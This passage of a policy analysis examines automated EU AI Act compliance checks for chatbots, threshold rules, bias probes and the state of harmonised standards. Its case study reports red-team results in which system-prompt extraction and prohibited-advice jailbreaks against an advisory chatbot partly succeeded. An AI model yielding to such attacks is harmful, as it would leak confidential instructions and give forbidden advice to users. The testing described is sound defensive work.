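| Continuous risk management (Article 9) | New instructions or documents change the answers without changing the model |
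| Foreseeable risks (Article 9) | A model may have abilities that nobody predicted |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | An automated agent can act before a person has time to intervene |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Free text has no single accuracy score, and "appropriate" gives no number |
| Examination for bias (Article 10) | There is no approval or refusal to count, and bias may lie in tone or caution |

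The first gap is the least convincing, because Article 10 is about data, and a chatbot that contradicts itself is more naturally a consistency problem under Article 15. The last two gaps are real and matter most here. Paul and Nandy chose gaps that current open-source tools can check, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

Their framework has 43 checks, each a coded rule that the system either passes or fails. Each run produces a record labelled with the relevant article. Fifteen checks, on the origin of the data and on risk management, run before the release is ready to deploy. Another 14, on robustness and biased output, determine whether it is deployed. The remaining 14 cover human oversight and logging while the chatbot is in use.

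Many of these checks need no difficult judgement. One is whether the language model's developer has published the summary of training data that Article 53 requires. The chatbot's provider does not have to describe training data it never had, but it must record the source of each example it used for fine-tuning (further training on its own material). It must also track versions of the retrieval corpus, the collection of documents the chatbot searches when answering. The oversight checks sort the system's actions by risk. A person must approve irreversible actions before the system takes them, while reviewers check moderately risky actions afterwards and see only a sample of the rest.

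Automated compliance checks are not new. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes several projects that turn legal requirements into tests within a development pipeline. More distinctively, Paul and Nandy apply the method to free text, where the provider has to invent the measure as well as the threshold.

### The threshold rule

For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate the lowest acceptable pass rate as follows:

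**deployed threshold = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)**

The pass rate is the share of test prompts that the chatbot handles properly. The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerated loss is the largest drop from the baseline that the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, which the provider takes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The provider records the baseline, tolerated loss and floor with their sources.

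Suppose a chatbot passes 92% of its test prompts and the floor is 90%. This example shows how much depends on the other two inputs.

| Claimed baseline | Tolerated loss | Threshold | Result at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | Fail |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | Pass |
| 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.90 | Pass |

All three rows describe the same chatbot, but its provider tolerates a larger loss in the second and claimed a lower baseline in the third. A provider that made an ambitious claim can therefore fail with the same product that would pass under a modest one. Competition may discourage providers from setting low thresholds, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider tested. But buyers can compare these levels only if the providers ran similar tests.

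The threshold can also fall over time. If the first provider releases a version that scores 0.94 and records that score as its new baseline, the next threshold is 0.91, and after another such step it reaches the floor. Keeping the baseline from the first assessment would prevent this.

Paul and Nandy add a second check, that the deployed threshold is at least as high as the floor. A provider that has applied the formula always passes, because the formula takes the larger of the floor and another number. The check would catch a threshold entered by hand that was too low, but it does not test whether the floor itself is high enough. The floor is the most important of the three inputs, because a provider can always lower the threshold to the floor by making a modest claim or setting a wide tolerance.

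The threshold is also the hardest of the three inputs to justify. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tasks. HELM can show what scores current models achieve, but somebody still has to decide what score is good enough for a chatbot that gives financial advice. If the provider decides, the provider has supplied all three inputs. For credit and hiring systems, it also carries out the conformity assessment itself (Article 43(2)), so nobody outside the company has to see the numbers before release.

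A simpler problem is that Paul and Nandy's robustness checks mainly test cybersecurity in the Act's sense, because most of the inputs are deliberate attacks. They use prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the chatbot reads), jailbreaks (attempts to get around its restrictions) and deceptive questions from the chatbot's field. A robustness test would include cases such as a customer misspelling "mortgage" or a retrieval corpus containing two contradictory rate tables. The formula would work equally well for such cases, but the provider would have to add them to the test.

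### What a recorded reason is worth

Paul and Nandy would accept much of this criticism. They write that their method makes the subjective choices visible without eliminating them, and that an assessor can contest a recorded derivation. How much this helps depends on how good the recorded reasons are.

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to a conventional credit-scoring model. They train it on a public data set of 1,000 German borrowers and define five checks, and their format includes a field for justifying each threshold. For gender, the ratio between the two groups' rates must exceed 0.80, a figure they take from the "four-fifths rule" of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. For age, it must exceed only 0.50. The four-fifths rule is not part of EU law, and it cannot justify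 the 0.50 threshold, which needs a separate reason. An assessor who sees both thresholds can at least ask about them, which supports Paul and Nandy's case for declaring them.

The gender check also shows that a threshold means little without an exact definition of the measure. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.818, which narrowly passes. But their breakdown by group gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Comparing the shares of women and men who did not receive the label being counted gives 64.84% and 72.32%, a ratio of 0.90, which would pass easily. A chatbot's provider has far more room to choose what to count than the provider of this system, which has only two possible outcomes.

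### Eight features of text

To measure bias in a chatbot's answers, Paul and Nandy use counterfactual probes, sets of prompts that differ only in the user's age band, income bracket, region or nationality, or implied gender. They then measure eight features of each answer.

| Feature | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation valence | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
| Risk framing | Words of caution relative to words of opportunity |
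| Hedging | Frequency of words such as "may" or "perhaps" |
| Recommendation strength | Number of direct instructions |
| Register | Reading difficulty, as a US school grade |
| Claim density | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualification rate | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Numeric specificity | Number of explicit figures |

The chatbot passes if none of the eight features differs significantly between groups. The provider declares the significance level, which limits false alarms but doesn't set a limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

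Measuring specific features of an answer, such as hedging and direct instructions, lets two people check a vague complaint about tone separately and agree on the result. Suppose a chatbot tells one customer to "fix your rate now" and tells another, who asks the same question but has a foreign-sounding name, that he "may perhaps wish to consider" doing so. The second answer has more hedging and fewer direct instructions.

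But a difference is not always bias. A good financial adviser is more cautious with a customer on a low income, who has less to fall back on, and may give different advice to people aged 25 and 64. Paul and Nandy's test would fail such an adviser, because it varies income and age and allows no significant difference in any feature. The provider could avoid this problem by declaring beforehand which attributes may affect which features. For example, it could allow income, but not nationality, to affect risk framing. That would fit Paul and Nandy's general approach, but it would also give the provider another choice that it could make in its own favour.

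The test can also miss serious bias. If a chatbot recommends a savings account to women and a share fund to men, in equally confident and readable prose, all eight features could be the same for both groups. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their features will miss biases they do not measure. For a particular chatbot, the most useful measure may be much simpler, such as which product it recommends.

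### The advisory chatbot

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two systems that companies were already using. The first is a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and answers 12,000 queries a day. It searches 84,000 documents, writes its answers with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter language model, and has a filter against prohibited advice. The company documented it with IBM's FactSheets, a standard format for describing AI systems, and audited it by hand every quarter. A manual audit by legal and engineering experts had confirmed eight problems, and the framework's 43 checks found the same eight.

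Five of them are missing records or reviews:

- The company rebuilt the retrieval corpus weekly without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%.
- It edited the prompt template three times in eight weeks, also without a compliance review.
- It did not log the "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary. Two identical queries could therefore produce contradictory advice, with nothing in the log to explain why.
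- For a third of the 42,000 examples used in fine-tuning, it had no record of the source. These came from a contractor with no documented quality process.
- Its risk register listed 14 risks, but none concerned the chatbot's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which it had acquired during fine-tuning.

The sixth problem was human oversight. Staff reviewed 50 answers a day, or 0.4%, which Paul and Nandy call far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. They do not report how many would be enough, which depends on what "detect" means. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, staff would need to review 59 a day, only nine more than they did. To estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, staff would need to review about 370.

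The seventh was that nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. Paul and Nandy ran 200 adversarial prompts. Attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions succeeded 23% of the time, and attempts to obtain prohibited advice 8%. Paul and Nandy report that both results violated the deployed threshold. The corresponding pass rates are 77% and 92%, so the threshold must have been above 92%, but they give neither its value nor the floor, baseline and tolerated loss behind it. This is a serious omission in a paper whose main principle is that providers should declare such numbers. The company had never run such a test, so it is also unclear where a baseline would have come from. If there was none, the floor alone set the threshold.

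The eighth problem was that the company had not tested for bias. In a probe of 500 queries that differed only in the user's implied demographics, three of the eight text features varied significantly, most strongly risk framing and recommendation strength. A competent adviser might also adjust those two features to a customer's age or income. Paul and Nandy do not break the result down by attribute, so it could be evidence of discrimination or of ordinary tailoring.

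The manual audit took 72 hours. The automated one took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing failures the checks flagged. The checks also add about 45 minutes to each release. If the 18 hours are typical, a company that audits every quarter would save more than 200 hours a year. However, Paul and Nandy don't report how long it took to write the checks and assemble the test prompts.

The saving is plausible because software is good at detecting missing log entries and changed documents, and most of the eight findings are of this kind. Even the seventh and eighth would count as problems without any threshold, since the company had run no tests. The case study is therefore better evidence for automating the search for missing records and tests than for the threshold rule.

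The trial also covered only two systems and was not independent, since Paul and Nandy designed the framework, chose the systems and reported the results themselves. The checks found everything the experts had found in the manual audit, but the checks and the audit may both have missed other faults. Because both systems had many faults, the study gives little idea of how often the checks would wrongly flag a sound system.

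### Doubts about the legal classification

The eight findings count as breaches of the high-risk rules only if the chatbot is high-risk. Paul and Nandy place it under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and treat the classification as settled. But they describe the chatbot as giving advice, and never explain how it evaluates whether somebody can repay a loan.

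The European Commission's *Essential Services* page suggests that the chatbot may not qualify as high-risk. It excludes customer-support tools from point 5(b) even if they help people complete a credit application or tell them how particular answers could affect their chances, as long as the tools take no part in the formal assessment. If the chatbot gives investment advice, it is even less likely to qualify, because the Commission does not regard buying shares or trading complex financial instruments as essential services under this point.

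The result could be different if loan officers consulted the chatbot about particular borrowers. In the neighbouring category of public benefits, the Commission treats a chatbot as high-risk if it influences a decision by answering a case handler's legal questions about an individual application. A similar chatbot in a bank's lending department would probably be high-risk too. But Paul and Nandy varied the user's demographics in their bias probe, which suggests that the users were customers seeking advice for themselves.

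Paul and Nandy's second case, a content generator that writes 3,500 marketing items a day, has a related problem. They themselves put it in the transparency tier. The checks again matched a manual audit, this time on four findings. The texts lacked the machine-readable mark that Article 50(2) requires. Descriptions of beauty products varied with demographic attributes. The company had no record of what was over-represented in the 18 months of marketing copy used for training. The safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful texts but let through 34% of 150 texts that were technically true but misleading. Only the missing mark breaches the articles that Paul and Nandy cite, because Articles 10, 11 and 15 do not apply to this tier. The other three findings may be good reasons to improve the product, and misleading advertising can violate consumer law, but a compliance tool should separate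 legal breaches from useful advice.

Paul and Nandy also give 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules take full effect, but this has since been postponed to December 2027. They count three violations across the two cases that could lead to fines. Two of them, the chatbot's lack of human oversight and of continuous risk management, cannot lead to fines before December 2027. The third, the generator's missing mark, breaches a duty that already applies. The delay does not weaken the argument for declared thresholds, but it gives the standards bodies more time to supply their own numbers.

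### Checks without thresholds

A provider could also declare which checks it will run without setting pass marks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. The activities include both tests of the system and controls on how the company works. For robustness, they include stress tests, simulated attacks, deliberately induced faults and a way to hand control to a person. For fairness, they include looking for gaps in the data, applying fairness metrics across protected groups and involving affected people in the design.

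Buscemi and colleagues set no thresholds and describe their mapping as non-prescriptive. This makes it usable for almost any system, but its instruction to verify that fairness metrics "are applied" gives little help to an assessor who wants to know whether a chatbot is fair enough. Such items can also be interpreted loosely. In their case study of a system that detects cyberattacks on Scania's vehicles, the entry for the check on biased data reports that the attack data "were balanced to ensure representative detection performance". This is sensible engineering, but it concerns types of attack rather than groups of people.

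They also warn that companies and countries may turn identical legal duties into quite different tests. Two providers who follow Paul and Nandy's method can still end up with different thresholds, such as the 0.90 and 0.94 in the worked example. But the method makes the difference easy to see, which a list of completed activities would not.

### Who should run the checks

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose automating both compliance checks and repairs, whereas Paul and Nandy have automated only the checks and left repairs to people. Marino and Lane argue that AI systems are becoming too complex, and change too often, for people to keep them compliant by hand. In their proposal, a program called the Inspector continually checks a system against the law. When it finds a breach, a second program, the Mechanic, repairs the system, for example by filtering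 the data or retraining the model, and the Inspector checks again.

Marino and Lane offer a blueprint, not a working system, but their blueprint includes a better way to evaluate one. They propose a collection of complete AI systems, some compliant and some not, with experts labelling the breaches in each. Testing an Inspector on this collection would measure how many breaches it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. They consider a wrong verdict of "compliant" especially harmful, because nobody then repairs the fault. Paul and Nandy's two case studies cannot reliably measure either kind of error.

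Such a collection is possible only if experts can agree on which systems comply. Marino and Lane concede that real grey areas in compliance would threaten the whole project. Paul and Nandy partly answer this by letting the provider settle a grey area with a declared number, which others can dispute. A program can then check the system against that number, but whether the number satisfies the Act remains a legal judgement.

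Marino and Lane also suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic. For a chatbot, the outside body could choose the test prompts and set the minimum, and the provider would fix whatever failed. A modest baseline would then matter much less, because the provider would no longer choose the minimum. But that minimum is the most important threshold, so taking it from the provider would give up part of Paul and Nandy's approach.

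## The case for detailed standards set outside the company

The European standards bodies could set the minimum that Paul and Nandy leave to the provider. The argument is that a provider's choice of measure is arbitrary, however well documented, until a standard names the tests for each kind of use. Suppose two companies sell hiring chatbots. One tests its chatbot with misspelt answers and the other with contradictory CVs, and each records a sensible reason for its choice. An authority can question either reason, but it cannot tell from the results which chatbot is more robust.

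Tamponi and colleagues make this argument about robustness and warn that overly general standards could lead to superficial compliance. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, apply it to AI standards as a whole. They write that without shared methods, every provider would have to invent its own way to prove compliance, and assessors could hardly compare cases.

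### Why the right test depends on the system

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the disturbances a system should withstand depend on its use, its data and its model.

A system's use includes its field, its task and the conditions in which people will use it. A hiring chatbot and a credit chatbot may run on the same language model, but the first deals with applicants who describe their work experience in a second language, and the second with customers who give their monthly income when asked for their annual income. A provider that tested only misspelt job titles would learn little about how the credit chatbot handles an incorrect income figure.

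Disturbances differ by type of data. Images may be affected by noise, blur or bad weather. In text, disturbances can affect characters, words or whole sentences. For example, a customer may type "morgage", write "home loan" instead of "mortgage", or phrase the whole question more casually. Each of these needs its own test. A model trained to resist attacks may also look more robust than it is if the training data are poor.

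Different models fail on different inputs, depending on their architecture and training settings. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a neural network during training, tends to improve accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. A provider that replaces its model may therefore have to change the robustness test as well as repeat it.

To show how much the tests can differ, Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of systems that detect disease in medical images. Both systems are convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model.

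| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital, and a US data set |
| Disturbance | Six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths | A change of population |
| Measure | AUC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeed | AUC before and after |

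The comparison does not prove that the two systems need different tests, because the research teams were studying different threats. Someone could also attack the tuberculosis system, and the kidney system would also be used on new populations. In addition, the attacks on the kidney system fall mostly under what the Act calls cybersecurity. If only robustness in the Act's sense counted, both systems would need a test for changed conditions, and only the conditions would differ.

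Even that smaller difference supports the case for detailed standards. A general instruction to "test for changed conditions" would not specify that the maker of the tuberculosis system should obtain X-rays from another country, or that the maker of a hiring chatbot should collect answers from people who write in a second language.

### General rules, sector rules and a shared list of methods

Tamponi and colleagues would keep general standards for principles, vocabulary and good practice, and add standards for particular fields. Each field would have a list of relevant disturbances, with their causes and possible remedies, arranged by use, data and model. A provider would work through the list at each stage of development and use it to choose tests, measures and thresholds.

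Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division and explain why a general standard cannot set the thresholds. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. A general standard should therefore define families of tests and let each sector standard set its own limits. In their example, a clinical standard would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and of healthy people whom the system classifies correctly) and require the system's confidence estimates to be accurate for each demographic group. A rail standard could use the same tests with quite different limits.

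For hiring chatbots, general standards might define how to insert typing errors into applicants' answers, and a recruitment standard might set how many applicants may change rank as a result. Nobody seems to be writing the recruitment standard. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 35 European AI standards under development in July 2026, and none of the major ones it names is for recruitment or credit.

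Tamponi and colleagues argue that the European Commission has in effect already asked for this second layer. Its 2023 request to the standards bodies allows specifications for particular fields and calls for them where relevant. Under the request, a standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre instead wants a few general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary, but it also wants those requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. But the Commission replaced the 2023 request in June 2025, so the wording they rely on matters only where the new request repeats it.

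Last, Tamponi and colleagues propose that the standards bodies maintain a repository of recommended methods. It would link each method to the risks it addresses, list its limitations, and show which benchmarks suit which tasks. Providers could report their experience and propose new methods. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, in which a national authority supervises tests under realistic conditions. The OECD already has a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, but Tamponi and colleagues find it out of date and not designed for choosing methods by context.

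A repository would help because benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while standards take years. But it fits awkwardly with the legal effect of standards, because the Commission reviews a fixed text before that text can protect a provider. If the text pointed to a list that changed every month, the protection would extend to methods the Commission had never reviewed. Tamponi and colleagues avoid this by making providers' contributions informative only, until an official update. A provider that adopted a new and better test before that update would do so at its own risk.

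### How a harmonised standard is made

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission. The Commission sent its request for the AI Act in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies.

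The wording of a draft standard determines what a provider must do. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An annex shows which provisions of the Act the requirements support. The draft then goes to public enquiry, where outsiders can comment, and normally to a formal vote by the national bodies.

CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure for the delayed AI standards in October 2025. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard skips the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and JTC 21 addresses the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

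Finally, the European Commission compares the standard with the Act and its request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Bisconti and Galisai describe independent consultants who scrutinise the annex, but the Commission has chosen to have its own staff assess the AI standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 as a first exercise. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

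### What the presumption of conformity gives a provider

A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. Suppose a cited robustness standard allowed 2% of applicants' rankings to change after minor typing errors, and a hiring chatbot stayed below that figure. Its provider would not have to explain why 2% is low enough, whereas a provider that had chosen the figure itself would have to defend it, along with its choice of typing errors and the way it counted changes.

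Providers may use and defend their own methods because standards are voluntary. Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the cited standard covers, so a company with an excellent quality management system gains no presumption that its chatbot is robust.

### Where the standards stand

This limit matters now because the only harmonised standard the Commission has cited for high-risk systems concerns quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for matters such as testing and data management.

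The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, is at public enquiry. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, dates the draft to November 2026. The standard covers bias in data and in system design, and refers in part to what the provider and deployer have themselves specified as unwanted.

Robustness and accuracy used to share a draft standard, prEN 18229-2, whose comment period in Serbia closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025). By July, Luxembourg's data sheet listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency. JTC 21 began a separate Part 5 on robustness, prEN 18229-5, on 4 August, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page shows. DIN lists the same starting date for Part 4, prEN 18229-4, which now covers accuracy.

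The change is easy to miss. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the accompanying summary describes transparency. AESIA's robustness guide also refers readers to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness. A provider that followed either reference could prepare for the wrong standard.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
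| Bias | prEN 18283 | Public enquiry, draft of November 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft listed for January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under development in July 2026 |
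| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 |

The split may also have moved the work away from what Tamponi and colleagues want. The old combined draft's scope included a method for adapting its general requirements to specific fields and applications. The new accuracy part's scope, on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, doesn't mention such a method and describes the document as "not specific to any particular sector". The standard could still contain one, since a scope is only a summary.

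The high-risk rules will apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, and the robustness standard will probably not be ready by then. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in late October 2025, so that standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard in November 2027, just before the rules apply. To be cited in time, the robustness standard would have to go to enquiry almost immediately, but the bias project took two years to reach that stage. JTC 21 can presumably save some time by reusing text from the combined draft.

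The record so far gives little reason to expect the standards on time. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are late again. The guidelines could help a chatbot's provider choose a test, but following them would not create a presumption of conformity.

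### International projects on generated text

ISO and IEC are working on three documents that come closer to chatbots. Luxembourg's data sheet lists all three as under development in July 2026:

- ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems
- ISO/IEC 25590, guidance on the quality of the output of generative AI applications
- ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems

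None of them yet gives providers a threshold they can rely on for chatbots. The second and third are unlikely to do so even when finished, because guidance consists mainly of recommendations. The first could be more useful, because a robustness test compares performance before and after a disturbance, and an agreed way to measure the accuracy of text would supply part of the method. Somebody would still have to decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

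A fourth project continues the series on neural networks that the bank could consult for its credit score. The draft of the series' third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers the use of statistical methods. It would apply to language models, which are neural networks, but its scope is neural networks in general. Tamponi and colleagues doubted in 2025 that this part alone could provide enough detail for different uses, and they found that existing and planned robustness standards largely do not cover generative models.

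Chatbots are also harder to standardise than credit scores. A standard test should give similar results in any competent laboratory, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose requiring stable measurements rather than identical answers. A laboratory would first fix the software version and random settings to obtain a baseline, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change. The two authors also think a single score is too fragile for generative systems, whose faults can depend on complex interactions with prompts and tools. A standard would need a family of tests precise enough for different laboratories to repeat yet open to new kinds of failure, a combination few existing standards have had to achieve.

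### Whether standards bodies may decide questions of rights

CE marking and harmonised standards have long been used for product safety, but *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that before the AI Act they had never been used to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can reasonably decide how much weight a lift cable must hold, but expertise in software gives nobody a special right to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates in lending, because that choice determines which people are refused loans.

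Under the EU's system for product rules, the EU institutions are supposed to make the political decisions and standards bodies only the technical ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) questions whether this division works for AI. It suggests that the Commission adopt its own rules, called common specifications, for safety and rights concerns that the standards do not address, and that a benchmarking institute take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

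The Commission reviews a standard before citing it and can refuse one that does not meet the Act's requirements. This safeguard is partial, because the Commission describes standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based", and says it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the law. The Act does not choose between fairness measures. If JTC 21 chose one and the Commission treated that choice as technical, no politically accountable institution would have made it.

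If no standard sets a limit, a company chooses its fairness measure alone and has an interest in choosing one that its product passes. A committee that includes consumer groups and trade unions has a stronger claim to decide than the seller does. The objection to a committee deciding is still a good reason to divide the work. JTC 21 could specify how to measure and report differences between groups, and the Commission could set the limits in common specifications, which Article 41 of the Act allows under certain conditions. Robustness needs this division less, because a tolerance for typing errors is mostly an engineering matter, unless the errors are more common in one group than another.

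### Closed drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how these standards are developed. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, to make consultants disclose their clients, and to improve the representation of societal interests. Earlier that year, it had asked the Commission for some of this information, and the Commission replied that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

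The Commission defended its role in a reply of 12 February 2026, for which the European Ombudsman thanked it in the letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and societal groups.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to its case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, it published a notice with a more critical title, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The two are compatible because the Ombudsman examines the conduct of EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. The Commission can therefore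 have acted properly while the drafting remains too closed.

Defenders of the process can point to the enquiry stage, when any stakeholder in a member country may comment on a draft without belonging to a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Some outsiders also take part much earlier. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

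The accelerated procedure weakens the first of these answers. If a trade union finds a serious gap in the bias draft, but the enquiry is positive and JTC 21 leaves the comments for the next version, the Commission may cite the standard with the gap still in it. ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential, so the union would have needed a seat in the committee to see the text before the enquiry. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright also restricts access to finished standards, so researchers often work with other definitions of robustness. A rejected applicant who wanted to know which test a hiring chatbot had passed might have to buy the standard.

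The standards bodies could correct most of these procedural faults by publishing drafts, minutes and affiliations. The thresholds that companies choose for themselves are no more open, since a provider need not consult anyone before setting them and need not publish its technical file.

### Providers that assess themselves

Even when a standard is set outside the company, the company may still assess its own compliance. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a third-party assessment before release, and even their providers may assess themselves if they have followed harmonised standards. For the other seven areas, including hiring and credit, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, which means the provider does the assessment. The provider would therefore decide for itself whether it had followed the robustness standard, and could then claim the presumption of conformity.

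The critics are right that detailed standards solve only part of the problem. A provider might run the prescribed test carelessly, or dishonestly repeat it until a version of the chatbot passed, and might not be caught until the chatbot had interviewed thousands of people.

Detailed external standards make a later inspection more useful. If a standard prescribes how to alter the applicants' answers and how to count changed rankings, a market surveillance authority can run the same test and compare its result with the provider's. If the provider has invented the test, repeating it only checks the provider's arithmetic, and the authority must first argue about whether it was the right test. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring providers to supply a software environment in which third parties can easily rerun the evaluation, which would help inspectors further.

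A standard should not publish the exact test prompts, however. Developers could train their chatbots on them, deliberately or by accident, and the chatbots would then pass without being robust. A safer standard would prescribe how to generate the prompts and let each tester generate a new set.

### What the delay changes

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for hiring and credit systems by sixteen months. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time.

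She is largely right about the duties for a hiring chatbot. Its provider must still examine the data for bias, make the system robust and prove that it has done both. Detailed standards would save the provider from having to design a test and defend it, but a prescribed set of tests may cost more to run than the modest one a small company would have chosen. Clearer instructions will not satisfy someone who thinks the duties themselves are excessive.

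The extra time helps providers only if the standards are published early enough to test against. JTC 21 began its separate robustness project eight days after the postponement took effect. A company that wants to sell a hiring chatbot in December 2027 cannot wait for that standard, because it has to build the product and collect test data well before then. It must choose its own robustness measures now, and may have to replace them when the standard is published.

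## The case for testing the underlying model

A company choosing robustness measures for a hiring chatbot could avoid much of the work if somebody had already tested the underlying language model. Thousands of chatbots may share one model. If 1,000 providers each check how it handles misspelt questions, they repeat the same work 1,000 times and get nearly the same result. On this view, the model's developer should test it once, and everyone who builds on it should rely on the results.

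The model's developer can also test more than a chatbot's provider, which often rents the model over the internet and can only send it prompts and read the answers. The developer can examine the training data, compare versions of the model and retrain it to correct a fault. Retraining fixes the fault in every chatbot that adopts the new version, while a provider can only work around it in its own chatbot.

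Testing the underlying model would also simplify supervision, because the Commission's AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most of the chatbots. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

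Article 53 of the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to include evaluation results in their technical documentation. Annex XI adds, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases in the training data. Article 53 doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what result is good enough, and it exempts free and open-source models from this documentation unless they pose systemic risks.

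Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models and significantly affect, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The category covers models above the training threshold of 10^25 operations and any models below it that the Commission designates. The developer must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art", which includes adversarial testing, and must protect it adequately against attacks.

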